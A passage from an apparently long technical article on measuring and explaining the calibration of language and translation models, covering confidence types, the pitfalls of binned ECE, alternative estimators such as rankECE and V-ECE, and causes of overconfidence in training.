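People who ask an LLM a question care whether the answer is right, however the model words it. Developers seldom publish calibration figures for answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report included some.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case, because a single token can carry the whole answer. But the letter A may appear as "A", "a" or "A.", which can be different tokens. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of such variants and rescale the totals so that the options sum to one. If the options A to D get 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 and the other half of the probability goes to words like "The",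 rescaling raises the confidence in A from 0.30 to 0.60.

Moore and colleagues tested 15 open base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. Instruction tuning made calibration worse on multiple-choice questions by many of their measures, but some measures improved on open-ended questions, so the effect of tuning also depends on the kind of prediction.

A program can score a short free-text answer by combining the probabilities of its tokens, but the score depends heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five models on four sets of questions and computed the geometric mean of the token probabilities for the same answers under different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 under the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The average ECE barely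 changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because the scores were mostly too low under the first prompt and too high under the second. The signed gap between average score and accuracy would have shown this change.

The new prompt also changed which answers scored highest. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 57 to 76 percent. Kim and Kang recommend scoring an answer with the prompt that produced it if the score will be used to decide whether the model gives that answer.

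The rule for marking answers also affects the result. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average, which makes any given confidence look more inflated.

Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, such as "80% sure". It works for almost any task without access to token probabilities, and it is often the only numerical confidence a user sees. It is separate from the token probabilities, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either can be well calibrated when the other isn't.

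Verbalised confidence is often uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. In Kim and Kang's tests, verbalised confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, worse than the token score under either prompt. When they gave the models ready-made answers to rate, a right answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and the two received the same number in 46 percent of pairs.

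Token probabilities, where available, allow a finer reading of the model's confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that stops generation after the model writes "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. Each digit stands for the midpoint of its range, so 9 means 0.95. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91.

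### Agreement between samples

Sampling many answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning gives a confidence that doesn't depend on wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. They used simple text matching to group most of the mathematics answers and another LLM to group the rest, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. The confidence is the largest group's share of the answers, and the prediction is right if that group's answer is right. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

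More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and these were typically overconfident.

Base models do surprisingly well, given that they are trained only to predict the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident in its most common answer on some group of questions but right only 60 percent of the time. It could lower its cross-entropy by making all phrasings of that answer a little less likely, and training should make such an easy improvement. This requires the model to predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings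 exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that training makes these improvements, and their experiments support the assumption.

The explanation also predicts miscalibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't foresee its answer before doing the work. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned this way were indeed miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even when only a modest share of the samples gave it. The right confidence again depends on which prediction is scored. If 60 percent of the samples agree on the right answer, a confidence of 0.6 is right for a single sample but too low for the majority answer.

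Sampling takes a lot of compute, but using fewer samples makes the estimated shares less accurate. With 50 samples, the standard error of a share is up to 0.07. With very few, the largest share is biased upwards, and with one sample it is always 1.

### Which unit suits which use

The best unit is the one on which somebody, or some program, will act:

| Use | Prediction and confidence | What counts as right |
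|---|---|---|
| Comparing training methods | Top token under teacher forcing | The next reference token |
| Checking the probabilities that feed beam search or sampling | Every token, with weighted ECE | The next reference token |
| Highlighting doubtful words in a draft | Each generated token's probability | An editor leaves the word unchanged |
| Accepting transcripts without review | Whole output, product of token probabilities | Exact match |
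| Sending doubtful translations to a reviewer | Whole output, any score fitted to past ratings | A human rating above a set level |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Rescaled probability of the option | The correct option |
| Deciding whether to answer an open question | Share of samples with the same meaning | Same meaning as the reference answer |
| Showing users a confidence | Verbalised number | Same meaning as the reference answer |

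An editor's corrections suit the third use better than an independent reference does, because a good editor leaves valid synonyms alone. When a use involves a confidence cut-off, such as skipping review above 0.9, the cut-off should be set with data collected under the same prompt and decoder that the system will use. Kim and Kang found that a confidence correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another, even for identical answers.

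## When calibration scores mislead

ECE is easy to compute once an evaluator has decided which predictions to score, but interpreting it takes care. A small test set tends to make the score too high, and the score is too low when overconfidence on some predictions cancels underconfidence on others. Even an accurate ECE can favour the wrong model when two models differ in how often they are right.

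### Sampling noise

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of zero. Suppose it makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8. On average 80 of them are right, but the number varies from one test set to the next, and the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. The ECE uses absolute gaps, so a lucky bin can't make up for an unlucky one. In a bin of n predictions with confidence p, chance alone produces an average gap of about

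√(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

For p = 0.8 and n = 100 this is 0.032. (The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation.)

In the five-bin example with 1,000 tokens, a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have an ECE of about 0.020 from sampling noise. The measured ECE was 0.0815, so noise alone can't explain it. An ECE of 0.025 on the same tokens would be hardly any evidence of miscalibration. Subtracting 0.020 from 0.0815 to correct for noise would be wrong, because noise inflates the score mainly in bins that are nearly calibrated. Where the true gap is large, chance shrinks the measured gap about as often as it widens it.

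The noise in a calibration score falls with more data and rises with more bins. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate the expected squared calibration error for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With M equal-width bins and N predictions, it is about M/(6N). For 15 bins and 1,000 predictions, that is 0.0025, or 0.05 after taking the square root. If an evaluator adds bins as the test set grows, keeping about 20 predictions in each, the expected squared error stays near 0.008 however much data there is.

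A simulation can estimate how much ECE chance alone produces, for any model and any binning. It keeps the recorded confidences but replaces each right-or-wrong mark with a random one, which is "right" with probability equal to the confidence. This makes the simulated predictions perfectly calibrated. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times shows the range of ECEs to expect from chance, and a real ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

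Both the formula and the simulation treat tokens as independent, although a muffled recording or an obscure topic can cause several errors in one sentence. If errors within 20-token sentences had a correlation of 0.1, an estimate of overall accuracy from 1,000 tokens would be only as precise as one from about 345 independent tokens (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)).

The remedy is to resample whole sentences. The program draws sentences at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test set, keeps all the tokens of each, and recomputes the score. The spread of scores over many repetitions then reflects the dependence between tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for question-answering language models, with 2,000 resamples of whole questions and the same questions for both models in a comparison. Resampled ECEs tend to be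 higher than the original because resampling adds noise, so the method is better suited to estimating the difference between two models than the ECE of one model.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose half of the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 92 percent of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 88 percent of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the binned gap is zero, although the confidence of every prediction is off by 0.10. A reviewer would be most likely to skip the predictions at 0.98, which are overconfident.

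*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that for any fixed set of bins, there are data for which the binned calibration error is zero but the true RMS calibration error is at least 0.49. In the proof, the model is underconfident in half of each bin and overconfident in the other half, so the errors cancel. With unlimited data, and so no sampling noise, the binned error is never higher than the true error.

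The same paper also tested a real image classifier for hidden error, after adjusting its confidences with a smooth curve fitted to separate data. On 25,000 test pictures, the calibration error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, but finer bins indicated that the error was at least twice as large.

An evaluator can check for cancellation by increasing the number of bins and seeing whether the score rises more than it does in the simulation. But Chatterjee and Barber cite a theoretical result that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of predictions, so a thousand times as many predictions justify only ten times as many bins.

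Finer bins don't help when the predictions whose errors cancel out have the same confidence. For example, a translation system might have confidence 0.90 on every token but be right 93 percent of the time on news, which makes up nine tenths of the test set, and 63 percent of the time on medical text. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent and its ECE is zero, but it is overconfident by 27 percentage points on medical text. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a similar example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated for the whole population but not for patients with a particular medical history. Calibration within each of many groups is a stronger requirement, called multicalibration. The practical check is to compute the ECE separately for each kind of text that matters.

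### Sparse bins and the MCE

A few tokens in a sparse bin can determine the MCE while barely changing the ECE. Suppose the lowest bin in the five-bin example, with a mean confidence of 0.15, held only two tokens and both were right. The MCE would rise from 0.10 to 0.85, yet even a perfectly calibrated model would get both right about once in 44 times. A bin with a single token at confidence 0.5 always has a gap of 0.5, whether the token is right or wrong.

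Equal-count bins keep a bin with very few predictions from determining the maximum calibration error (MCE). With equal-width bins, an evaluator can exclude bins with fewer than 100 predictions from the MCE, which keeps the standard error of each remaining bin's accuracy at or below 0.05, and report how many predictions were excluded. The MCE still tends to be too high because it is the largest of many noisy gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model has 15 bins, each with a standard error of 0.04, its expected MCE is about 0.08. An evaluator who simulates a perfectly calibrated model to get a reference value for the expected calibration error (ECE) should therefore get one for the MCE too.

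The abbreviation MCE can also mislead, because in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* it stands for marginal calibration error, an average over classes, rather than maximum calibration error.

### Tiny changes that cause large jumps

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows with a two-point example that the ECE can jump when the predictions barely change. To adapt the example to translation, suppose a program estimates the probability that its translation of a sentence is acceptable. Half of the sentences come from a source whose translations are always acceptable, and half from a source whose translations never are. If the program gives every sentence 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives sentences from the first source 0.5 + ε and sentences from the second 0.5 − ε, for some tiny ε, each group has its own predicted probability.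 That probability differs from the group's true rate by 0.5 − ε, so the ECE jumps from zero to almost 0.5.

The binned ECE depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With 15 equal-width bins, both groups fall into the middle bin and the score is zero. With 10 bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates them and the score is almost 0.5.

Błasiok and colleagues propose a measure without such jumps. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would turn the model's predictions f(x) into perfectly calibrated ones:

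distance(f) = min E|f(x) − g(x)|, over all perfectly calibrated g

In the example, the distance to perfect calibration is at most ε, because moving every prediction back to 0.5 makes the model perfectly calibrated. The distance is never larger than the ECE, because replacing each confidence with the true accuracy at that confidence always gives a calibrated model, and the average change this requires equals the ECE.

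The distance from calibration depends on the inputs, but most evaluations record only the model's confidences and whether each prediction was correct. Błasiok and colleagues prove that these records can in general determine the distance only to within a square root, so a true distance of 0.01 may be hard to tell from one of 0.1. They recommend that people who want to keep using binned ECE shift all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance. With 15 bins this adds 0.067, which is more than the ECE of many models, so the bound is useful only with narrow bins and plenty of data.

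A small distance from calibration can also mislead. If the shift in the example were reversed, so that good translations got 0.499 and bad ones 0.501, the distance would still be no more than 0.001, but software that accepts everything above 0.5 would accept only the bad translations. Here the ECE of 0.501 reflects a real problem. Gopalan and Hu list four things a calibration measure should do: support decisions, be easy to estimate, change little when the predictions change little, and extend beyond two outcomes. They judge that the ECE meets only the first criterion and that no known measure meets all four.

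Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Flawed Is ECE?* that real models are rarely at a point where the ECE jumps. With finitely many inputs, a jump can occur only where the model gives two of them exactly the same probability. They built a smoothed ECE, which adds random noise to the logit behind each confidence before comparing confidence with accuracy, and proved that it has no jumps. In the two-point example, the binned ECE swung between 0 and 0.5 as they varied the number of bins, while the smoothed version stayed near zero for all but the largest amounts of noise.

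On real classifiers, the two scores were nearly equal. Chidambaram and colleagues tested three network designs on two sets of small images and a wider range of designs on ImageNet, with up to 100 bins. On the small images, the same model was also best calibrated by both scores, whatever the number of bins. They say the evaluation is not comprehensive, and it included no sequence models. The result probably carries over to token probabilities, because they vary continuously, as image classifiers' confidences do.

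When language models verbalise their confidence, they repeat a few round numbers. Values such as 0.8 and 0.9 lie exactly on the boundaries of ten equal-width bins, so a rounding error in the software can move thousands of answers into the next bin. It is safer to give each stated value its own bin.

### Why no estimator is always accurate

All the binning problems arise because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence.

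Suppose that all of a model's confidences are very close to 0.5 and no two are equal. In one case, every prediction is right with probability 0.5, so the model is calibrated. In another, each exact confidence has a fixed outcome, assigned without any pattern, so predictions at 0.50012 might always be right and those at 0.50013 always wrong. The accuracy at each value is then 0 or 1, and the squared calibration error is 0.25. But a test set contains each value only once, so in both cases the evaluator sees the same random-looking mixture of right and wrong predictions. Any estimator therefore has the same average value in both cases, and that average must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

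Chatterjee and Barber state the general result that if a model can produce every confidence in some interval around c, then for any estimator there are data on which the estimator's average estimate differs from the true squared error by at least c(1 − c)/2, or by an amount arbitrarily close to that. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the test set.

The second world is absurd as a description of a real model, and ruling it out makes estimation possible. Every method for continuous confidences assumes that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence, which is plausible but can't be verified from the data. Evaluators who have only a few distinct confidences, such as the share of ten samples that agree, don't need the assumption, because they can count the correct answers at each value.

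### Three better estimators

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* recommends a correction for noise that meteorologists developed. It subtracts from each squared gap an estimate of what chance contributed:

debiased squared error = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × [ (acc(m) − conf(m))² − acc(m)(1 − acc(m))/(nₘ − 1) ]

In the five-bin example, debiasing lowers the squared error from 0.0077 to 0.0067 and the RMS error from 0.088 to 0.082. The correction matters more when each bin holds few predictions. The paper proves that, for a given precision, the number of predictions needed is proportional to the number of bins with the uncorrected estimator, but roughly proportional to its square root with the debiased one. The debiased estimate of squared error can be slightly negative for a well-calibrated model. Debiasing does not correct for cancellation, and for the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, the paper offers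 only a heuristic version without a proof.

Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, has no bins at all. The program sorts the predictions by confidence, from c₁ to c_N, with marks y₁ to y_N (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and multiplies each error by the next one in the list:

rankECE = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁), for i = 1 to N − 1

Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same confidence, but their chance errors are independent. At confidence 0.8, a calibrated model's error is +0.2 for the four predictions in five that are right and −0.8 for the one that is wrong. These errors average to zero, so the products of neighbouring errors do too. If only 70 percent of the predictions are right, the average error is −0.1 and the average product is 0.01, which equals the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Squaring each error instead would add the chance variation to the score.

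RankECE estimates the squared calibration error, not the ordinary ECE. Its expected value is never above the true squared error and, with at least four predictions, is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Binned scores don't have the second property. Chatterjee and Barber compared the measures on four classifiers that judge whether product reviews are positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. RankECE stayed closer than the binned scores did to the reference value, which they computed from 50,000 reviews with a debiased binned estimator. The accuracy of the binned scores depended on the number of bins, and ten bins worked for two of the classifiers but not for the other two.

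The fine resolution makes rankECE noisy, because each product involves only two predictions. For a calibrated model, its standard error is about the square root of the average of c²(1 − c)², divided by √N. With 10,000 predictions spread evenly over the confidence range, a score must exceed 0.003 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A model with an RMS calibration error of 0.055 would exceed that threshold only about half the time. If accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, a debiased score with 15 bins is much less noisy.

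V-ECE, the estimator of Berta and colleagues, keeps the ordinary absolute error and guards against noise in another way. It splits the test set into five parts, fits a correction function g on four of them, and uses the fifth to find out whether the corrections go in the right direction:

V-ECE = average over held-out predictions of sign(g(c) − c) × (y − c)

If the correction function g lowers a confidence of 0.8 where the true accuracy is 0.7, the prediction contributes 0.1 to the score on average. If g mistakenly raises the confidence, the prediction contributes −0.1. A poor correction function can therefore only reduce the expected score, so V-ECE never exceeds the true error on average. The size of g's correction doesn't affect the score.

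Berta and colleagues tested estimators on real classifiers' predictions, paired with new outcomes they generated from known probabilities. For two-outcome tasks, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data were too high in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for the variants of V-ECE. The standard V-ECE's estimate was typically 84 percent of the true error. It was no more accurate overall than an ECE with 15 equal-count bins, so its main advantage is that it usually errs on the low side. If both V-ECE and the binned ECE show substantial miscalibration, noise is an unlikely explanation. However, the classifiers in these tests used tabular data and had at most 26 classes, far fewer than the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

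### Calibrated but uninformative

Estimating calibration error more accurately doesn't help when it is the wrong thing to optimise. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. For example, a system that is right on 90 percent of tokens gets an ECE of zero, apart from noise, by reporting 0.90 confidence every time.

The Brier score does distinguish such a system from a useful one. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the mark:

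Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Its expected value splits into two parts, where a(c) is the accuracy at confidence c:

E[(c − y)²] = E[(c − a(c))²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second is small when the confidences separate predictions that are nearly always right from predictions that are nearly always wrong. Here are three systems with the same accuracy of 90 percent:

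| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on all tokens | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 0.99 on 80% of tokens, 0.54 on the rest | 0.99 and 0.54 | 0 | 0.0576 |
| 1.00 on 80% of tokens, 0.60 on the rest | 0.99 and 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.0584 |

The third system is overconfident and has the worst ECE, but it is far more useful than the first, and its Brier score is almost as good as the second's.

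The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an event has probability v and the forecaster reports u, the expected score is (u − v)² + v(1 − v), which is lowest at u = v. Cross-entropy is also proper, but it has no upper limit, so a single wrong prediction made with near-certainty can dominate the average. In the Brier score, one prediction can add at most 1 to the sum. The ECE is not proper. If half of the predictions are right 60 percent of the time and the other half are always right, a model that reports 0.8 for everything has an ECE of zero, the same as one that truthfully reports 0.6 and 1.0.

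The Brier score can't replace the ECE because it combines calibration with the ability to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. A model can therefore improve its Brier score while becoming more overconfident.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

If two models give every answer a confidence of 1, and one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.5. The difference comes entirely from accuracy, and neither model's confidence scores indicate which answers to doubt. Their Brier scores are also 0.1 and 0.5.

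Yang and colleagues show that this happens with less extreme models too. Suppose two models, one with 70 percent accuracy and one with 50 percent, both average 0.95 confidence on their right answers and 0.85 on their wrong answers. If both are overconfident in every bin, each model's ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which is 0.22 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

To see how often accuracy decides such comparisons, they paired small with large models, and models using more reasoning with the same models using less. They tested eight pairs on five sets of questions with three kinds of confidence. The bigger the difference in accuracy, the bigger the difference in ECE tended to be, with a correlation of −0.67. They then repeated each comparison with accuracy controlled in three ways:

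- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- They reweighted one model's answers so that its share of right answers matched the other's.
- They had both models rate the same pool of answers.

In 265 of 720 comparisons, the model with the better original score had the worse score after the control. Of these reversals, 122 (about one in six of all comparisons) held up in at least 95 percent of the resampled data sets. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

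One of the larger differences involved Qwen2.5, an open model family, on trivia questions with verbalised confidence. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 41 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.328, while the 72-billion-parameter model was right 72 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.206. Reweighting the larger model's answers to 41 percent accuracy raised its ECE to 0.400, clearly worse than the smaller model's. On questions that both models got right or both got wrong, their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.276 for the larger and 0.270 for the smaller. When they rated the same answers, the larger model was clearly better again, with an ECE of 0.186 against 0.284.

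Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, but it can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If a model has confidence 0.9 on every answer and is right 90 percent of the time, its ECE is zero. Reweighting its answers to 50 percent accuracy leaves its confidence at 0.9 and raises its ECE to 0.4. So if reweighting reverses a ranking, that doesn't prove the original ranking was wrong.

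The right comparison depends on the claim. Someone choosing a system to deploy should use the uncontrolled ECE, because the always-certain model with 50 percent accuracy will mislead its users more often. To claim that one model's confidences better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it is necessary to control for accuracy. The same distinction applies to training methods, because a method that raises an overconfident model's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent can lower its ECE by 0.02 even if the model's confidences stay the same.

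### What to report beside the ECE

- The number of predictions and of sentences, and the number and type of bins.
- Accuracy and mean confidence, which also give the signed gap.
- The average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences, from simulation.
- A 95 percent interval from resampling whole sentences, for the difference in ECE when comparing two models.
- A reliability diagram with the count in each bin.
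- The Brier score or the cross-entropy on the same predictions.
- For models whose accuracies differ by 10 points or more, the ECE on the predictions that both got right or both got wrong.

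## Why sequence models become overconfident

A model that minimised cross-entropy over all possible text would be calibrated, so overconfidence in models trained with this loss needs an explanation.

Sequence models become overconfident largely because a training set contains only a sample of all possible text. Most long contexts occur in it only once, followed by a single token. A large network can learn these cases one by one. If the token after such a context is "big", the loss is lowest when the network gives "big" a probability of 1, even if other translators would have chosen a different word.

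### Why the logits keep growing

Once a model ranks the right token first, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its logits. In the first section's example, the logits for "big", "large", "great" and "tall" were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the model has learned its training sentences so well that its first choice, "big", is always right on them, but on new sentences of the same kind "big" is right 80 percent of the time and "large" 20 percent.

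| Logits multiplied by | Confidence in "big" | Loss on training sentences | Loss on new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.440 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.145 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.600 |

The training loss falls each time the multiplier doubles. The loss on new sentences is lowest at a multiplier of about 1.8, where the confidence is 0.83, and rises at higher multipliers. Accuracy on new sentences stays at 80 percent throughout, because the multiplier doesn't change the order of the candidates. Tracking only the training loss and the accuracy on new sentences would therefore not reveal the overconfidence.

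The logits keep growing in this way only if the network has enough capacity to get nearly all of its training tokens right, including the unpredictable ones, and sees the same examples repeatedly. If both conditions hold and training never stops, every confidence approaches 1. The ECE on new data then approaches the error rate (Carrell, Mallinar et al., 2022, *The Calibration Generalization Gap*), which is 0.20 in the example.

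### Capacity and regularisation

Guo and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in 2017 with experiments on image classifiers. They trained residual networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Deeper and wider networks could make fewer errors but had substantially higher ECE. Increasing weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, kept lowering ECE well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises the signals inside a network, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.

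They also followed one 110-layer network through training. After a scheduled cut in the learning rate, its cross-entropy on test images began to rise while its test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 percent. The network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class, much as in the lower rows of the table.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. But they varied depth, width and weight decay separately, so their tests are good evidence that these settings affected calibration in those networks. The claim that greater capacity harms calibration by making logits grow is an inference from the training curves. Size alone can't be the cause, since Carrell and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Minderer and others that found newer image networks well calibrated.

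Wang and colleagues repeated the test of size on English–German translation, measuring calibration on text the models generated themselves. A translation model has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the output. They enlarged either both parts or the encoder alone:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | BLEU | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88 | 27.65 | 14.26 |
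| Both parts deeper | 220 | 28.86 | 14.99 |
| Only encoder deeper | 145 | 29.09 | 14.28 |
| Both parts wider | 264 | 28.66 | 16.09 |
| Only encoder wider | 160 | 28.97 | 14.83 |

The larger encoders improved the translations but had little effect on calibration, so most of the added calibration error seems to come from the decoder. The increase is small, though, and even the wider model's ECE is less than two points above the standard model's.

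Regularisation made a bigger difference. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, lowered ECE from 25.49 to 20.75 percent in models trained on one-hot targets. It also raised BLEU from 23.03 to 27.52, so some of the improvement in calibration probably came from better translations rather than lower confidence.

### Confident tokens and the earlier layers

Overconfidence can also hold back accuracy, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. Chorowski and Jaitly describe how this could happen in a speech recogniser that spells words letter by letter. After "q", the decoder can predict "u" from spelling alone. If it gives "u" a probability of 0.999, the gradient on that logit is only 0.001 in size, compared with 0.5 for a letter predicted with probability 0.5. The layers that process the recording receive their training signal through the logits,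 so they learn almost nothing from that letter.

The gradient formula shows that the signal must shrink. It is less certain that this does much damage, because Chorowski and Jaitly did not measure how well the lower layers learned. They found that a network made fewer errors when trained on softened targets, which keep the gradient from fading. But softened targets also reduce overfitting in general, which could explain the result.

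### End tokens and spread-out attention

Translation models have further weaknesses because, unlike picture classifiers, they have to end their output and keep track of a source sentence. Kumar and Sarawagi looked for these weaknesses in their six published translation models.

The end-of-sequence token was much worse calibrated than the other tokens. When one English–German model predicted the end of the sentence with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the human translation ended there only 60 percent of the time. The older, recurrent models gave the end token too much probability, while the one Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave it too little. Kumar and Sarawagi suggest that the models make poor use of coverage, meaning how much of the source sentence they have already translated.

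Kumar and Sarawagi also suspect attention, the mechanism by which the decoder chooses which source words to draw on. Attention gives each source word a weight and passes on the weighted average of the words' representations. A decoder that splits its attention evenly between two words receives one blended vector, and the output layer has no record that the choice was unclear. If this contributes to miscalibration, calibration should be worse where attention is widely spread. They measured the spread by entropy and compared tokens above and below a threshold. In an English–Vietnamese model, weighted ECE was 13.0 percent with spread-out attention and 9.0 percent with focused attention. Three other models showed smaller differences in the same direction.

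A German–English model showed the opposite pattern, with 2.3 percent for spread-out attention and 3.8 percent for focused attention. The figure was higher for spread-out attention only among predictions with probabilities between 0.8 and 1, at 5.9 percent compared with 3.9 percent.

These are correlations. Attention may spread out on tokens that are hard for other reasons, such as rare words or long sentences, and those reasons could cause the miscalibration. Kumar and Sarawagi improved calibration by adjusting the probabilities according to coverage and attention entropy, which shows that the two signals help to predict where a model is miscalibrated. To show that they cause the miscalibration, someone would have to change how a model uses attention or coverage, retrain it and measure its calibration again.

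### Context the model wrote itself

Exposure bias is another possible cause, since a model trained with teacher forcing never learns what tends to follow its own mistakes. If it leaves out the subject of a sentence, it may still assign high probability to the next few words, because such words followed a correct beginning in the training data. Its confidence then stays high while its accuracy drops.

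Wang and colleagues attribute the large calibration gap between generation and teacher forcing to exposure bias, although they used different rules in the two settings for marking a token as correct. Exposure bias can't be the only cause of overconfidence, since Kumar and Sarawagi found five of six models overconfident even under teacher forcing, where the preceding tokens are always correct. Dropout also lowered calibration error in generation by almost five points without exposing the model to its own mistakes.

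An unfamiliar history does not always make a model overconfident. The base language models that Cao and colleagues sampled from became less confident, relative to human text, as their own output grew longer. To test the effect directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical translation models, one on true histories and the other partly on its own output, then score both with the same rule. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kumar and Sarawagi did this.

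### Why pretraining tends to leave models calibrated

Before instruction tuning, large language models are usually not the most overconfident, even though they have far more capacity than any of these networks. This is probably because developers train them on so much text that most of it appears only about once. Each new batch is effectively a test set, so inflated logits raise the loss immediately. The last column of the table of growing logits shows the loss such a model is trained on, which is lowest at moderate confidence.

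Carrell and colleagues tested the effect of repeated data directly. They split a network's calibration error into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

In their experiments, the first part was nearly always close to zero. A network that has memorised its training set is right every time with a confidence of 1, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set. The second part, which they call the calibration generalisation gap, was never larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between the error rates on test and training data. A network that does about as well on new data as on its training data should therefore be well calibrated.

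To show this, they trained the same small network in two ways to tell cars from trucks, using the same number of training steps. One version was trained on 10,000 pictures, each used 100 times, and the other on a million different pictures, each used once. With repeated pictures, the test ECE was below 0.05 early on, when the network still got more than 20 percent of the pictures wrong. The ECE then rose until it nearly equalled the test error. With fresh pictures, the ECE stayed low throughout.

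This experiment changes the right variable, but in a small image classifier. Carrell and colleagues say that neither regularity holds universally, and they prove neither. The result does fit Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated among base language models that answered questions directly, so the more capable models weren't worse calibrated. Greater capacity appears to do little harm to calibration when models train on fresh data.

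Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simpler version, for whole texts, of the argument about easy improvements that Nakkiran and colleagues apply to answers. Let A be the set of texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Call the total probability it gives them q, and the share of real texts that belong to A r. Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that everything again sums to one. The cross-entropy changes by

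log(1 + (s − 1)q) − r log s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q − r. If the model puts half its probability on A but only 40 percent of real texts fall in A, the slope is 0.1, and shrinking s slightly lowers the loss. The slope is zero only when q equals r. A model that has reached a minimum of the loss and can make this kind of adjustment must therefore be calibrated in this limited sense.

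The argument covers one threshold at a time, which is a weaker requirement than a low ECE. It also concerns the loss on real text, not on a memorised training set, so it too depends on plenty of fresh data. Calibration doesn't make a model truthful, either. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated base model will make errors at a rate roughly equal to the fraction of such facts that appear only once in its training data.

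### What instruction tuning changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example replies with a cross-entropy loss. They may then train it on people's preferences between replies, or use reinforcement learning.

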